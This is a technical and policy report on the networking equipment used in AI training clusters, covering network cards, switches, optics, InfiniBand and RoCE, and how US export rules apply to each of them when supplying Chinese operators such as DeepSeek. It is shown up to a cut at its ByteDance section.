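# Networking equipment for Chinese AI clusters under US export controls

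## What does the network in an AI cluster do, and what is it made of?

An AI cluster is a large group of accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend processors. A network connects them so that thousands can work on a single job. It consists of cards in the servers, switches in the racks and optical links between them. Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, put the network at roughly 20% of the cost of training the most advanced models. US export controls have restricted the sale of accelerators to China far more tightly than the sale of network equipment, much of which Chinese operators have bought from the American companies Nvidia and Broadcom. How much Washington could gain by restricting network equipment too depends on what each part does, who makes it, and how much a worse part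 would slow the cluster.

### Why training needs many accelerators

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, which training gradually adjusts. At two bytes each, 100 billion parameters fill 200 GB of memory. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training often needs four to ten times as much memory as the model itself, because it must also store intermediate results and gradients, the calculated corrections to each parameter. An Nvidia H100 accelerator has 80 GB of memory.

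Finishing training in a reasonable time takes more chips than fitting the model in memory. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) estimates both requirements for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. About 102 H100s could hold the parameters, gradients and related records, but finishing the training in 60 days would take about 18,500, if each sustained 40% of its peak speed. Meta reported using more than 16,000.

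Engineers divide the work in several ways and usually combine them:

- Data parallelism gives each accelerator, or group of accelerators, a full copy of the model and a different share of the training data.
- Pipeline parallelism places successive layers of the model on different accelerators, which pass intermediate results down the line.
- Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside a single layer.
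- Expert parallelism applies to models made of many specialised sub-networks ("experts"), and spreads those over the accelerators.

All of these create traffic, and data parallelism is the simplest example of why the traffic recurs at every step. Each copy of the model processes its own batch of text and computes its own gradients. If each copy applied only its own gradients, the copies would become different models. So before every update, the accelerators add their gradients together, and each applies the same total. No accelerator can start the next step until it has received that total.

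### How long the exchange takes

Engineers call this operation an all-reduce: it sums a block of data across all participants and returns the result to each of them. A common way to do it arranges the N accelerators in a ring. Each cuts its gradients, of total size S, into N chunks. In the first phase every accelerator sends a chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the sum on, and after N − 1 rounds each accelerator holds one finished chunk. In the second phase the finished chunks travel round the ring for another N − 1 rounds until everyone has all of them. Each accelerator therefore sends S/N bytes 2(N − 1) times. If its connection carries B bytes per second,

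time ≈ 2(N − 1)/N × S/B

The factor 2(N − 1)/N is 1.75 for eight accelerators and approaches 2 for large N, so each accelerator in a bigger ring sends only slightly more data. A better schedule cannot reduce this volume. *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023) cites a theorem by Patarasuk and Yuan that in any all-reduce at least one participant must send 2(N − 1)/N × S. Some switches can get around this bound by doing part of the adding themselves.

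For a model with 70 billion parameters and two-byte gradients, S is 140 GB. Vendors rate network links in gigabits, and a 400 Gb/s card carries 50 gigabytes per second. For large N, the exchange takes 2 × 140/50, or about 5.6 seconds. With a 200 Gb/s card, which carries 25 GB/s, it takes about 11.2 seconds. For comparison, a whole training step of DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 Nvidia accelerators took about 20 seconds, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's account of the hardware behind that model.

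These figures overstate the delay in practice. A 70-billion-parameter model does not fit on one accelerator during training. If eight accelerators, each with its own network card, share each copy of the model, each sends only an eighth of the gradients, and the two times fall to about 0.7 and 1.4 seconds. Much of the remaining communication can overlap with computation, since an accelerator can send the gradients of the layers it has finished while it works on the rest. Congestion lengthens the delay, because every accelerator has to wait for the slowest.

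The delay a slower network causes, after overlap between communication and computation, varies greatly from job to job. Bonato's group recorded real workloads and calculated how their running time would change on other networks. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on 128 accelerators, going from 100 to 200 Gb/s roughly halved the time per step. Going from 800 to 1,600 Gb/s saved little time and nearly doubled the cost of the network. Bandwidth had very little effect on the running time of Grok, a 314-billion-parameter model from xAI running on 4,096 accelerators, because computation took up most of that time. The method gives the best time each network allows and ignores congestion, so a poor network could slow a job more than calculated. With faster accelerators, computation would also hide less of the communication.

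### Scale-up and scale-out networks

Gradients cross the network once per update. Tensor parallelism is far more demanding. In its basic form, every layer of the model needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, according to Avesani's group. Xu and colleagues calculated that, for eight accelerators running Llama 3.1 405B, finishing one all-reduce in one to two milliseconds takes 235 to 470 GB/s per accelerator. The fastest network cards on sale carry 100 GB/s, so clusters contain two kinds of network.

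A scale-up network connects a small group of accelerators so that they work almost as one machine. Nvidia's version, NVLink, connects the eight accelerators in a typical server or the 72 in one of its larger racks. Bonato and colleagues give typical delays of a few hundred nanoseconds and bandwidths above 600 GB/s. A scale-out network joins these groups into a cluster of thousands of accelerators. Its delays are in the microsecond range, and each link carries 25 to 200 GB/s. Engineers try to keep tensor parallelism inside the scale-up network and send gradients over the scale-out network.

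Scale-up networks are growing. Manufacturers now build supernodes, in which one scale-up network connects dozens to thousands of accelerators. Huawei's CloudMatrix384, for example, runs such a network over optical links. One reason to pay for a supernode is the demand for fast answers from trained models. Zhao and colleagues estimated that, if communication were the only limit, DeepSeek-V3 would have a theoretical ceiling of 67 tokens (word fragments) per second over 400 Gb/s network cards and about 1,200 over a 72-accelerator NVLink rack.

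US export controls have already affected scale-up links. To comply with the rules, Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with NVLink bandwidth cut from 900 to 400 GB/s, counting both directions. DeepSeek trained on the H800 and avoided tensor parallelism in training because of the reduced bandwidth.

### InfiniBand and RoCE

Scale-out networks for AI rely on remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other machine's processor. Ordinary network software copies data several times as it passes through the operating system, and at hundreds of gigabits per second that copying becomes a bottleneck. With RDMA, the network cards read data directly from the sending accelerator's memory and write it directly into the receiving accelerator's memory.

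InfiniBand is a network technology designed for RDMA from the start, with its own cards, cables and switches. Nvidia has supplied almost all of it since buying the Israeli firm Mellanox. The alternative is RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet). Its current version wraps RDMA traffic in standard internet packets that Ethernet switches from many manufacturers can carry.

InfiniBand and Ethernet differ in how they avoid losing data when traffic piles up. An InfiniBand port transmits only when the next port has free buffer space. An Ethernet switch traditionally waits until it is running out of room, then sends a pause signal back towards the source. *Characterizing the Impact of Congestion in Modern HPC Interconnects* (2026) credits InfiniBand with superior performance and warns of dependence on a single vendor. In DeepSeek's tests with very small messages, InfiniBand took 2.8 microseconds between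 servers on the same switch, and the Ethernet-based RoCE took 3.6. Across several switches, they took 3.7 and 5.6 microseconds. A difference of about two microseconds is negligible in a gradient exchange that lasts a second, but it matters when a model answering a user makes a long series of short exchanges.

InfiniBand also costs much more, and its switches typically had 64 ports, while RoCE switches had 128. DeepSeek's engineers found that a larger weakness of RoCE is its default routing, which can send several heavy flows over the same link while other links are unused. Adaptive routing largely fixes this by spreading packets over several paths.

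Buyers have been moving to Ethernet. It made up about two-thirds of data-centre switch sales in AI clusters in the first quarter of 2026, despite a rebound in InfiniBand, according to Dell’Oro Group's *Ethernet Extends Lead in AI Scale-Out Networks Despite Strong InfiniBand Rebound* (2026). By the third quarter, sales of Ethernet switches for AI clusters had doubled and shipments of 1.6 Tb/s ports had passed one million, according to DIGITIMES's *全球AI後端乙太網路交換器3Q26銷售額倍增 1.6T出貨破百萬埠* (2026). Operators have also begun large-scale use of Ethernet in scale-up networks, which have long relied on proprietary links. The shift gives Chinese buyers more suppliers to choose from, since a RoCE network does not have to come from Nvidia.

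### The path of one message

Before an accelerator in one rack sends gradients to an accelerator at the other end of the hall, a communication library determines what data each accelerator sends and where. The library is NCCL on Nvidia hardware and HCCL on Huawei's.

The chunk goes first to the network card (NIC), which reads it from the accelerator's memory and cuts it into packets. DeepSeek's servers had eight accelerators, each with its own 400 Gb/s card for this traffic. Nvidia's ConnectX line leads the market for such cards. Broadcom competes with the Thor Ultra, an 800 Gb/s card for RoCE. *Broadcom’s Open Ethernet Fabric*, from the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, contrasts the card with Nvidia's proprietary systems.

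The card sends the packets to an optical module, a plug-in part about the size of a finger that turns electrical signals into light. Copper cable works only over short distances at these speeds, so longer runs need fibre and a module at each end. The module contains lasers and usually a signal-processing chip. Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks* attributes the move to 1.6 Tb/s partly to advances in both. Two Chinese companies, Innolight and Eoptolink, are among the largest makers of finished modules.

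At the other end of the fibre, a second module turns the light back into an electrical signal and passes it to a switch. The switch chip reads each packet's destination and forwards the packet to the right port. Circuits at the edge of the chip, called SerDes, send and receive the signals, and their number and speed determine the chip's capacity. Broadcom, the main independent supplier, began volume shipments of its Tomahawk 6 in March 2026. That chip has 512 lanes of 200 Gb/s each, for a total of 102.4 terabits per second, or "102.4T". A switch maker can group the lanes into 64 ports of 1.6 Tb/s or leave them as 512 ports of 200 Gb/s. Marvell also sells switch chips. Cisco has a 102.4T chip too, the G300, but uses it in its own switches, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Cisco’s Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric*. Nvidia also builds switches around its own chips.

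The first switch passes the packets up to a second, which passes them down to a third near the destination. Another card there writes the data into the receiving accelerator's memory and sends back an acknowledgement. If every link is optical, the outward trip uses two cards, three switch chips and eight optical modules.

Rankings of the firms that sell whole switches depend on which market is measured. Liang (2026), in *Nvidia GPU-network ecosystem tops data center Ethernet switches*, cited figures from the research firm IDC that ranked Nvidia first by revenue across all data-centre Ethernet switches in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of firms including Arista, Cisco, Huawei and HPE. For AI clusters alone, Dell’Oro Group ranked Celestica, a Canadian contract manufacturer, first in the same quarter.

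### Fat trees and the value of ports

No single switch has enough ports for a large cluster, so operators connect switches in tiers. They usually use a fat tree, in which each switch below the top tier has as much capacity to the tier above as to the devices below it. In principle, this lets all the endpoints send at full speed at once.

If every switch has k ports, each bottom switch, or leaf, in a two-tier tree connects k/2 endpoints below and uses its other k/2 ports to reach the top switches, or spines. Each spine uses one port to connect to each leaf, so the tree can have k leaves and k × k/2 = k²/2 endpoints. A third tier joins k groups of switches, each serving k²/4 endpoints, for a total of k³/4. With 64-port switches, two tiers serve 2,048 endpoints and three serve 65,536.

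A third tier raises the cost per endpoint and adds hops for packets. A full two-tier tree needs 3/k switches per endpoint and a three-tier tree needs 5/k, which is two-thirds more, and the third tier also requires extra optics. The comparison by Zhao and colleagues lists 96 switches for the smaller tree and 5,120 for the larger, at an estimated $4,390 and $7,500 per endpoint.

DeepSeek kept to two tiers by building parallel networks, or planes. Each of the eight accelerators in a server connected to a different plane, so eight planes of 2,048 endpoints each could serve 16,384 accelerators. The company deployed just over 2,000, citing policy and regulatory constraints.

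These formulas square or cube the port count, so a switch chip with more ports can connect far more endpoints. Tomahawk 6 with 512 ports could connect 131,072 endpoints in two tiers, close to the figure of about 128,000 accelerators that an analyst cites in Broadcom's announcement (2026). Each port then runs at only 200 Gb/s, so an accelerator that needs more bandwidth must connect to several planes. Halving the ports from 64 to 32 cuts a two-tier tree to 512 endpoints, which is one disadvantage of relying on older switch chips.

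### What a buyer can get separately

Network cards, optical modules and scale-out switches are sold separately by their own suppliers, and a buyer can use them with another company's accelerators. Scale-up parts mostly come built into a system, so a rule that blocks the sale of an Nvidia rack also blocks the NVLink switches inside it. The same customer can still buy network cards or optical modules unless a rule covers those too.

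| Part | Main suppliers | How it is sold |
|---|---|---|
| Network card | Nvidia, Broadcom | Separately, or fitted in a server |
| Optical module | Innolight, Eoptolink and others | Separately |
| Ethernet switch chip | Broadcom, Marvell | Separately, to switch makers |
| Ethernet switch | Nvidia, Celestica, Arista, Cisco, Huawei | Separately |
| InfiniBand switch | Nvidia | Separately |
| NVLink circuits | Nvidia | Inside the accelerator |
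| NVLink switch chip | Nvidia | Inside a server or rack system |
| Huawei scale-up links and switches | Huawei | Inside a supernode |

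## Which network equipment do US export rules cover?

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) determine which network equipment American companies may sell to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. A seller may need a licence because of what the product is, who will receive it, or what the recipient will do with it. Each item on the US control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which helps determine which countries it needs a licence for. Powerful accelerators, and the servers and racks that contain them, need a licence for China. Network cards and Ethernet switches sold on their own generally do not, unless BIS has blacklisted the buyer or the seller knows of a restricted use. It is less clear whether InfiniBand switches need a licence.

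### Limits on an accelerator's own links

The first rules on AI chips did limit data transfer, but only by the accelerator itself. In October 2022, BIS created ECCN 3A090 for advanced chips that met both of two conditions. The chip's computing power, measured in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to be at least 4,800. Its total transfer rate to and from other chips, excluding memory, had to be at least 600 GB/s, counting both directions.

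Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its NVLink connections carry 600 GB/s. The data-transfer condition suited a rule aimed at large clusters.

It also gave Nvidia an easy way to comply. The A800 kept the A100's computing power but had only 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, the same as the H800. The lower bandwidth mainly affected tensor parallelism. A total of 400 GB/s is 200 GB/s each way, a little below the range that Xu and colleagues calculated for tensor parallelism, while the H100's 450 GB/s each way is near the top. The scale-out network was unaffected, since an H800 server could use the same 400 Gb/s network cards as an H100 server.

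A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the 600 GB/s condition and kept the one on computing power, which it called total processing performance (TPP). The H100 and H800 both perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so each has a TPP of 15,824 (989 × 16). Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence to be exported to China, however slow its links.

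BIS added a threshold for performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres, so that buyers could not get around the TPP limit by combining many small chips that were each below it. The main control also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

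Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under both tiers. Because link speed no longer counted, Nvidia could give it the H100's full 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth. The H20 was far slower at arithmetic than the H800 but had more than twice the scale-up bandwidth. This bandwidth and its fast memory suited the H20 to running trained models, which often depends more on moving data than on arithmetic.

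The US government made link speed a licensing criterion again in April 2025. It told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to export the H20 to China, according to Nvidia's quarterly filing for the period to July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. BIS can impose such a requirement by notifying a company directly, without changing the published control list. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments.

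| Accelerator | TPP | NVLink, both directions | When Nvidia first needed a licence for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | August 2022 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 GB/s | August 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 GB/s | October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | April 2025 |

The latest relaxation does not depend on link speed. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some accelerators, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and the applicant must meet further conditions. The H200 has the same 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth as the H100. The relaxation has led to few sales, partly because the Chinese government restricted purchases. Nvidia said H200 shipments under these licences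 made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in its latest reported quarter.

### How the control list treats switches and network cards

BIS has added and removed link speed inside an accelerator as a control criterion, but it has not created a comparable control for scale-out network equipment. The closest existing entry is ECCN 4A003.g, which covers equipment "specially designed" to combine the performance of digital computers through external connections that carry more than 2.0 GB/s (16 Gb/s) per link in one direction. A 400 Gb/s port is 25 times faster. Almost all the active equipment in a modern AI cluster exceeds that threshold, so a product's classification depends on its purpose and on the exceptions.

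The exceptions are broad. The entry excludes "communications channel controllers", "network access controllers", internal connections such as backplanes and buses, and passive equipment such as simple copper cables. The EAR defines a network access controller, roughly, as an assembly that connects a computer to a shared network and picks out the packets addressed to it, which describes an ordinary network card well.

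A card outside 4A003.g usually falls under ECCN 5A991, the entry for less sensitive telecommunications equipment. Only anti-terrorism controls apply to that entry as a whole, and they do not require a licence for an ordinary civilian buyer in China. Most Ethernet switches also fall under 5A991. Telephone companies, offices and cloud providers use them for all kinds of traffic, so it is hard to argue that they were specially designed to combine computers. That is easier to argue for a switch designed for AI clusters.

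InfiniBand switches fit the wording of 4A003.g better, because their main use is joining servers into a cluster, but the wording does not settle whether they are covered. Exporters classify their own products and can ask BIS for a formal decision when they are unsure. If the entry covers a switch, the seller needs a licence on national-security grounds to export it to China, unless an exception applies.

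NVLink switches usually fall under ECCN 4A090, which covers computers and assemblies that contain controlled accelerators, because Nvidia sells the switches inside such systems. Nvidia lists one of these, the 72-accelerator GB200 NVL72 rack, among the products that need a licence. A switch sold separately would contain no accelerator, so 4A090 would not cover it on that basis. It might also fall outside 4A003.g, which excludes internal connections, although the switch links many separate circuit boards.

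Many network cards and switches can encrypt traffic, which may place them under 5A002 or, for mass-market products, 5A992. Two versions of the same card can have different ECCNs if only one encrypts data. A licence exception lets companies send many 5A002 products to private customers in China, with stricter conditions for government buyers.

Switch chips sold without the switch have a separate code, ECCN 3A991.p. It covers otherwise uncontrolled chips that exchange at least 150 GB/s with other chips, again counting both directions. A 51.2T switch chip moves 6,400 GB/s each way, or 12,800 GB/s in total, about 85 times the threshold. Like 5A991, this entry does not by itself require a licence for civilian buyers in China.

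| Equipment | Likely ECCN | Licence for an ordinary civilian buyer in China? |
|---|---|---|
| Server or rack with controlled accelerators, including its cards and NVLink switches | 4A090 or a related code | Yes |
| Network card without encryption | 5A991 | No |
| General-purpose Ethernet switch | 5A991 | No |
| Card or switch with encryption | 5A002 or 5A992 | Often no, but conditions may apply |
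| Switch chip | 3A991.p | No |
| InfiniBand switch | 4A003.g or 5A991 | Depends on the classification |
| NVLink switch sold separately | Unclear | Unclear |

One part of the EAR does use the term "advanced networking equipment", in its rules for validated end users, which are data centres abroad that BIS has approved in advance to receive controlled chips. CustomsMobile's copy of the text, current to August 2026, lists such equipment under codes 4A003.g, 5A001, 5A002.a and 5A992.a. An approved data centre must show that it does not depend on equipment under these codes from companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The provision does not restrict what American suppliers may sell to China.

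Nvidia's disclosures support the view that its network products are still largely free of such controls. In the August 2026 filing, Nvidia warned that Washington could extend the controls to its network equipment, including fast interconnects, to prevent buyers from building large clusters for training the most advanced models. Nvidia describes its existing restrictions chip by chip in the same document, so it would have little reason to present network controls as a future risk if its InfiniBand business in China already depended on licences.

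In the same filing, Nvidia appears to read the April 2025 requirement more narrowly than its wording suggests. It describes the requirement as covering the H20 and "any other circuits" that reach the H20's interconnect bandwidth. Taken literally, that could include switch chips, which move far more than the H20's 900 GB/s.

Nvidia's next quarterly filing could change this account, but the company missed the deadline. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, reported on 5 December that Nvidia had found serious weaknesses in its financial controls and planned to file within a five-day extension. The company's independent directors have also widened an internal investigation to include possible breaches of export rules.

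### When the buyer's plans create a licence requirement

A part that normally needs no licence can still need one if it is meant for a supercomputer. Section 744.23 of the EAR requires a seller to apply for a licence if it knows that a covered item will go into a supercomputer in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or into a component for one. The EAR counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by ignoring obvious signs.

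The EAR define a supercomputer as a system that fits within 41,600 cubic feet and has a peak speed of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) The volume limit corresponds to 400 racks measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet.

Many AI clusters are large enough to qualify. An H100 performs up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so about 1,500 of them reach the 64-bit limit. The H800 has very little 64-bit capacity but matches the H100's 32-bit speed, so about 3,000 reach the 32-bit limit. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which total about 137 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic and fall below that limit. AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, which the definition doesn't count. A cluster could be very good at training without qualifying if its accelerators were built mainly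 for those formats, or if its racks took up more space than the definition allows.

A cluster that meets the definition is a supercomputer even if its accelerators are Chinese, so an American company could need a licence to supply switch chips for it. Section 744.23 therefore has a wider potential reach over network equipment than the controls on Nvidia's accelerators, which do not affect clusters without American accelerators.

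Whether the supercomputer restriction covers a part depends on the part's export classification code. When BIS first issued the rule in October 2022, the restriction applied to chips under 3A991 and five other entries, and to computers, assemblies and components under a similar list. Both lists included 5A002 and 5A992, and the second also included 4A003, but neither included 5A991. The restriction therefore required a licence for a bare switch chip that the seller knew would go into a Chinese supercomputer, but not for a finished Ethernet switch under 5A991. BIS has since amended the section, so a supplier cannot safely rely on the 2022 wording.

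The knowledge requirement is probably the greater weakness. When an operator orders thousands of cards for a named cluster, the supplier learns a good deal about how they will be used. But a company that sells switch chips to a Chinese switch maker may not know who will buy the finished switches, and the same model can be used by a bank, a video site or an AI cluster.

Another rule, section 744.21, lets the government stop sales to military users in China. It applies to a list of otherwise lightly controlled items, including equipment under 5A991. It does not cover ordinary cloud companies unless they support military work.

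### The November 2026 rule on remote access

For years, Chinese companies could lawfully rent accelerators that they could not import. Wiley (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing power over a network fell outside the EAR. BIS confirmed that position in 2014. Controls on shipments did reach Chinese companies abroad. Holland & Knight (2026) describe BIS guidance that advanced accelerators need a licence, wherever they are shipped, when the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. But these controls did not cover a Chinese company that only rented time in a foreign-owned data centre, because it received no goods.

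The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, largely closed that route. According to the agency's press release (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule.

The new section, 744.24, applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its accelerators will go into a data centre that gives a company based in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, a "significant" amount of computing power. The rule defines "significant" as more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,824, so it takes 759 of them to exceed the limit. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so it takes about 333.

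A cluster of 758 H100s is small by current standards. It would take about four years to train Llama 3.1 405B at the efficiency that Xu and colleagues assumed. A Chinese company could still use it to train smaller models or run existing ones.

The limit applies across "linked data centers" as well as at a single site, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Linked data centres are facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator rents a Chinese customer 750 H100s at each of two sites, each site provides 11,868,000 TPP and is within the limit. But if the sites are linked, their combined 23,736,000 TPP exceeds the limit and the operator needs a licence.

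Without such a provision, an operator could split a large order among several buildings and connect them with fibre. How close the link must be to count is less clear. Almost all commercial data centres have some connection to others, and many cloud companies balance ordinary traffic among sites that never share a training job. Morrison Foerster advise companies to consider whether to separate their Chinese customers' computing from the rest, and to comment on how aggregation works before the consultation closes in January 2027.

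The licence requirement in section 744.24 covers items under ECCN 3A090, except high-bandwidth memory, and ECCN 4A090. It also covers related codes for encryption products that contain controlled accelerators, as well as associated software and technology. Networks help determine when the section applies, but it does not add switches or network cards to the items that need a licence. A network card inside a covered server is part of the controlled system, but the section does not cover a separate shipment of switches to the same data centre.

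The rule continues to apply to covered items after they are exported, so an operator may need a licence if it later begins to serve a large Chinese customer. Sellers cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products with only a small share of American content. Data centres that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

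The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. The rule also introduced a licence requirement for advanced accelerators going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of reshipment to restricted buyers. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from that requirement if the exporter reports the shipments.

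### Chinese network companies on the Entity List

The tightest restrictions on ordinary network parts depend on the buyer. The Entity List names organisations to which companies may not send specified items without a licence. For the main Chinese technology companies on the list, the licence requirement covers everything subject to the EAR. The same Ethernet switch chip can therefore need a licence for some Chinese buyers and not others.

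BIS added Huawei and dozens of its affiliates to the Entity List in May 2019. In 2020 it extended Huawei's license requirement to many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so Huawei could not avoid the requirement just by buying from foreign suppliers. BIS added New H3C Semiconductor Technologies, the chip-design arm of the switch maker H3C, in November 2021. In March 2023 it added Suzhou Centec, which designs Ethernet switch chips, and Inspur Group, a server manufacturer that also sells network equipment. H3C's main switch business and its rival Ruijie appear to have stayed off the list, which leaves them free to buy American switch chips for ordinary civilian products.

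A listing can also restrict a chip designer's access to manufacturing. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that in October 2023 BIS listed two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, then needed a licence to supply the listed companies. A separate foundry rule applies to advanced chips more generally.

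Subsidiaries have been a weak point in the restriction because BIS traditionally treated a legally separate company as exempt unless the list named it, even if a listed company owned it. In September 2025 the agency adopted an affiliates rule, which extended the restriction to any company at least 50% owned by one or more listed organisations. It suspended the rule that November as part of a trade truce with Beijing. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, so the rule has returned unless Washington extended the suspension, and it is unclear whether it did.

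In the network industry, the rule would mainly affect unlisted subsidiaries and joint ventures of companies such as Huawei and Inspur. It would not extend the restriction on New H3C Semiconductor to H3C as a whole, because the restriction passes only from an owner to the companies it controls. To stop American chip suppliers from selling to H3C's switch business, BIS would have to list that business or its owner, or put a new control on the chips.

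## How do Chinese operators connect the Nvidia accelerators they have?

Chinese AI companies still rely heavily on Nvidia accelerators, although few new ones are arriving. *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an analyst's estimate that Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China. DeepSeek connected its accelerators with Nvidia's InfiniBand cards and switches. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent run RoCE over Ethernet switches from suppliers other than Nvidia, and all three have worked on replacing Nvidia's network cards or the software used with them.

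### DeepSeek's InfiniBand cluster

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in 256 servers. Inside a server, each accelerator had 200 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, of which about 160 GB/s was usable. For traffic to other servers, each accelerator had its own Nvidia ConnectX-7 InfiniBand card, which carries 50 GB/s, or about 40 GB/s in practice with small messages. Zhao and colleagues explain that eight fast cards per server helped make up for the NVLink bandwidth that Nvidia had cut to comply with US rules. A ninth card connected each server to a separate storage network over RoCE.

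The InfiniBand switches each had 64 ports of 400 Gb/s and were arranged in the eight parallel planes described earlier. The cluster had 2,048 accelerators, so each plane had 256 endpoints. A plane of that size needs eight leaf switches and four spine switches by the fat-tree formula, so the whole cluster needed about 96 switches.

To send data to an accelerator on a different plane, an accelerator first passes it over NVLink or the server's internal bus to a neighbour on that plane. NCCL handles this automatically. To see whether the detour slowed training, DeepSeek's engineers rewired the cluster as a conventional single-plane network for comparison. The multi-plane network processed 272.80 billion tokens a day and the single-plane network 272.52 billion, a difference within measurement error. Both used about 44% of the accelerators' peak arithmetic speed.

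The planes make a large cluster much cheaper because they avoid a third tier of switches. Zhao's group estimated that a full eight-plane network of 16,384 accelerators would need 768 switches and cost $72 million. At the group's price per endpoint for a three-tier network, connecting the same number would cost about $51 million more. These estimates come from a general pricing method, so they don't show what DeepSeek paid.

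The ConnectX-7 network card also limited the design. Ideally, each card would have several ports on different planes and spread a single connection across all of them. Packets would then arrive out of order, which the ConnectX-7 could not fully support. Its successor, the ConnectX-8, supports four planes.

### How DeepSeek reduced traffic between servers

In DeepSeek-V3, the network carries each token's data to the accelerators that hold the experts it needs, then carries the results back. For each token, the model chooses eight of a layer's 256 routed experts and also uses one expert that all tokens share.

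Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with eight servers, each holding 32 of the routed experts. Let t be the time needed to send one token's data over InfiniBand. DeepSeek reduced the traffic in two steps:

1. Sending a separate copy to each of the eight chosen experts would take 8t. Instead, the sending accelerator transmits one copy to each server that holds any of them, and NVLink distributes it inside that server. If the experts are on M servers, the InfiniBand transfer takes Mt.
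2. The model may choose experts on at most four servers, so the transfer never takes more than 4t.

If the model chose experts at random, a token's eight experts would be spread across about 5.3 of the eight servers on average. Forwarding over NVLink would cut the average from 8t to about 5.3t, and the four-server limit cuts it further, to at most 4t.

Each token's data is about 7,000 numbers. DeepSeek sends them to the experts at one byte each, half the usual size, so a copy is about 7 KB and takes 0.175 microseconds to send at 40 GB/s. For a batch of 4,096 tokens on each accelerator, sending eight copies of each token would take about 5.7 milliseconds per layer, and sending four would take about 2.9 milliseconds.

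This limits which experts the model can choose and requires the accelerators to do some of the forwarding themselves. During training, communication took up as many as 20 of the H800's 132 processing units. DeepSeek's engineers would like future network hardware to take over that work.

The routing limit also shows that engineers can adapt a model to a slower network. An operator with slower network cards could set the limit at two or three servers, though the model might lose some quality.

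### How much InfiniBand's lower latency is worth

DeepSeek's engineers found InfiniBand 1.9 microseconds faster than RoCE when data crosses several switches, and they prefer it for latency-sensitive work. Their model of how fast DeepSeek-V3 could answer users gives an idea of how much that difference matters.

In that model, the accelerators alternate between two small batches, computing one while they exchange data for the other. Each batch needs two exchanges per layer, one to send tokens to the experts and one to collect the results. With 61 layers, each new token requires 61 × 2 × 2 = 244 exchanges. Adding 1.9 microseconds to each would add about 0.46 milliseconds to the ideal time of 14.76 milliseconds, or roughly 3%. Congestion could make the real delay larger, but the basic difference in latency would not stop DeepSeek from using RoCE.

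Nvidia's software might be harder to give up. DeepSeek uses a feature called InfiniBand GPUDirect Async, which lets an accelerator instruct the network card directly. Without it, the accelerator has to notify the server's main processor, which then instructs the card. A replacement card without a similar direct path to the accelerator would add this extra delay.

### ByteDance

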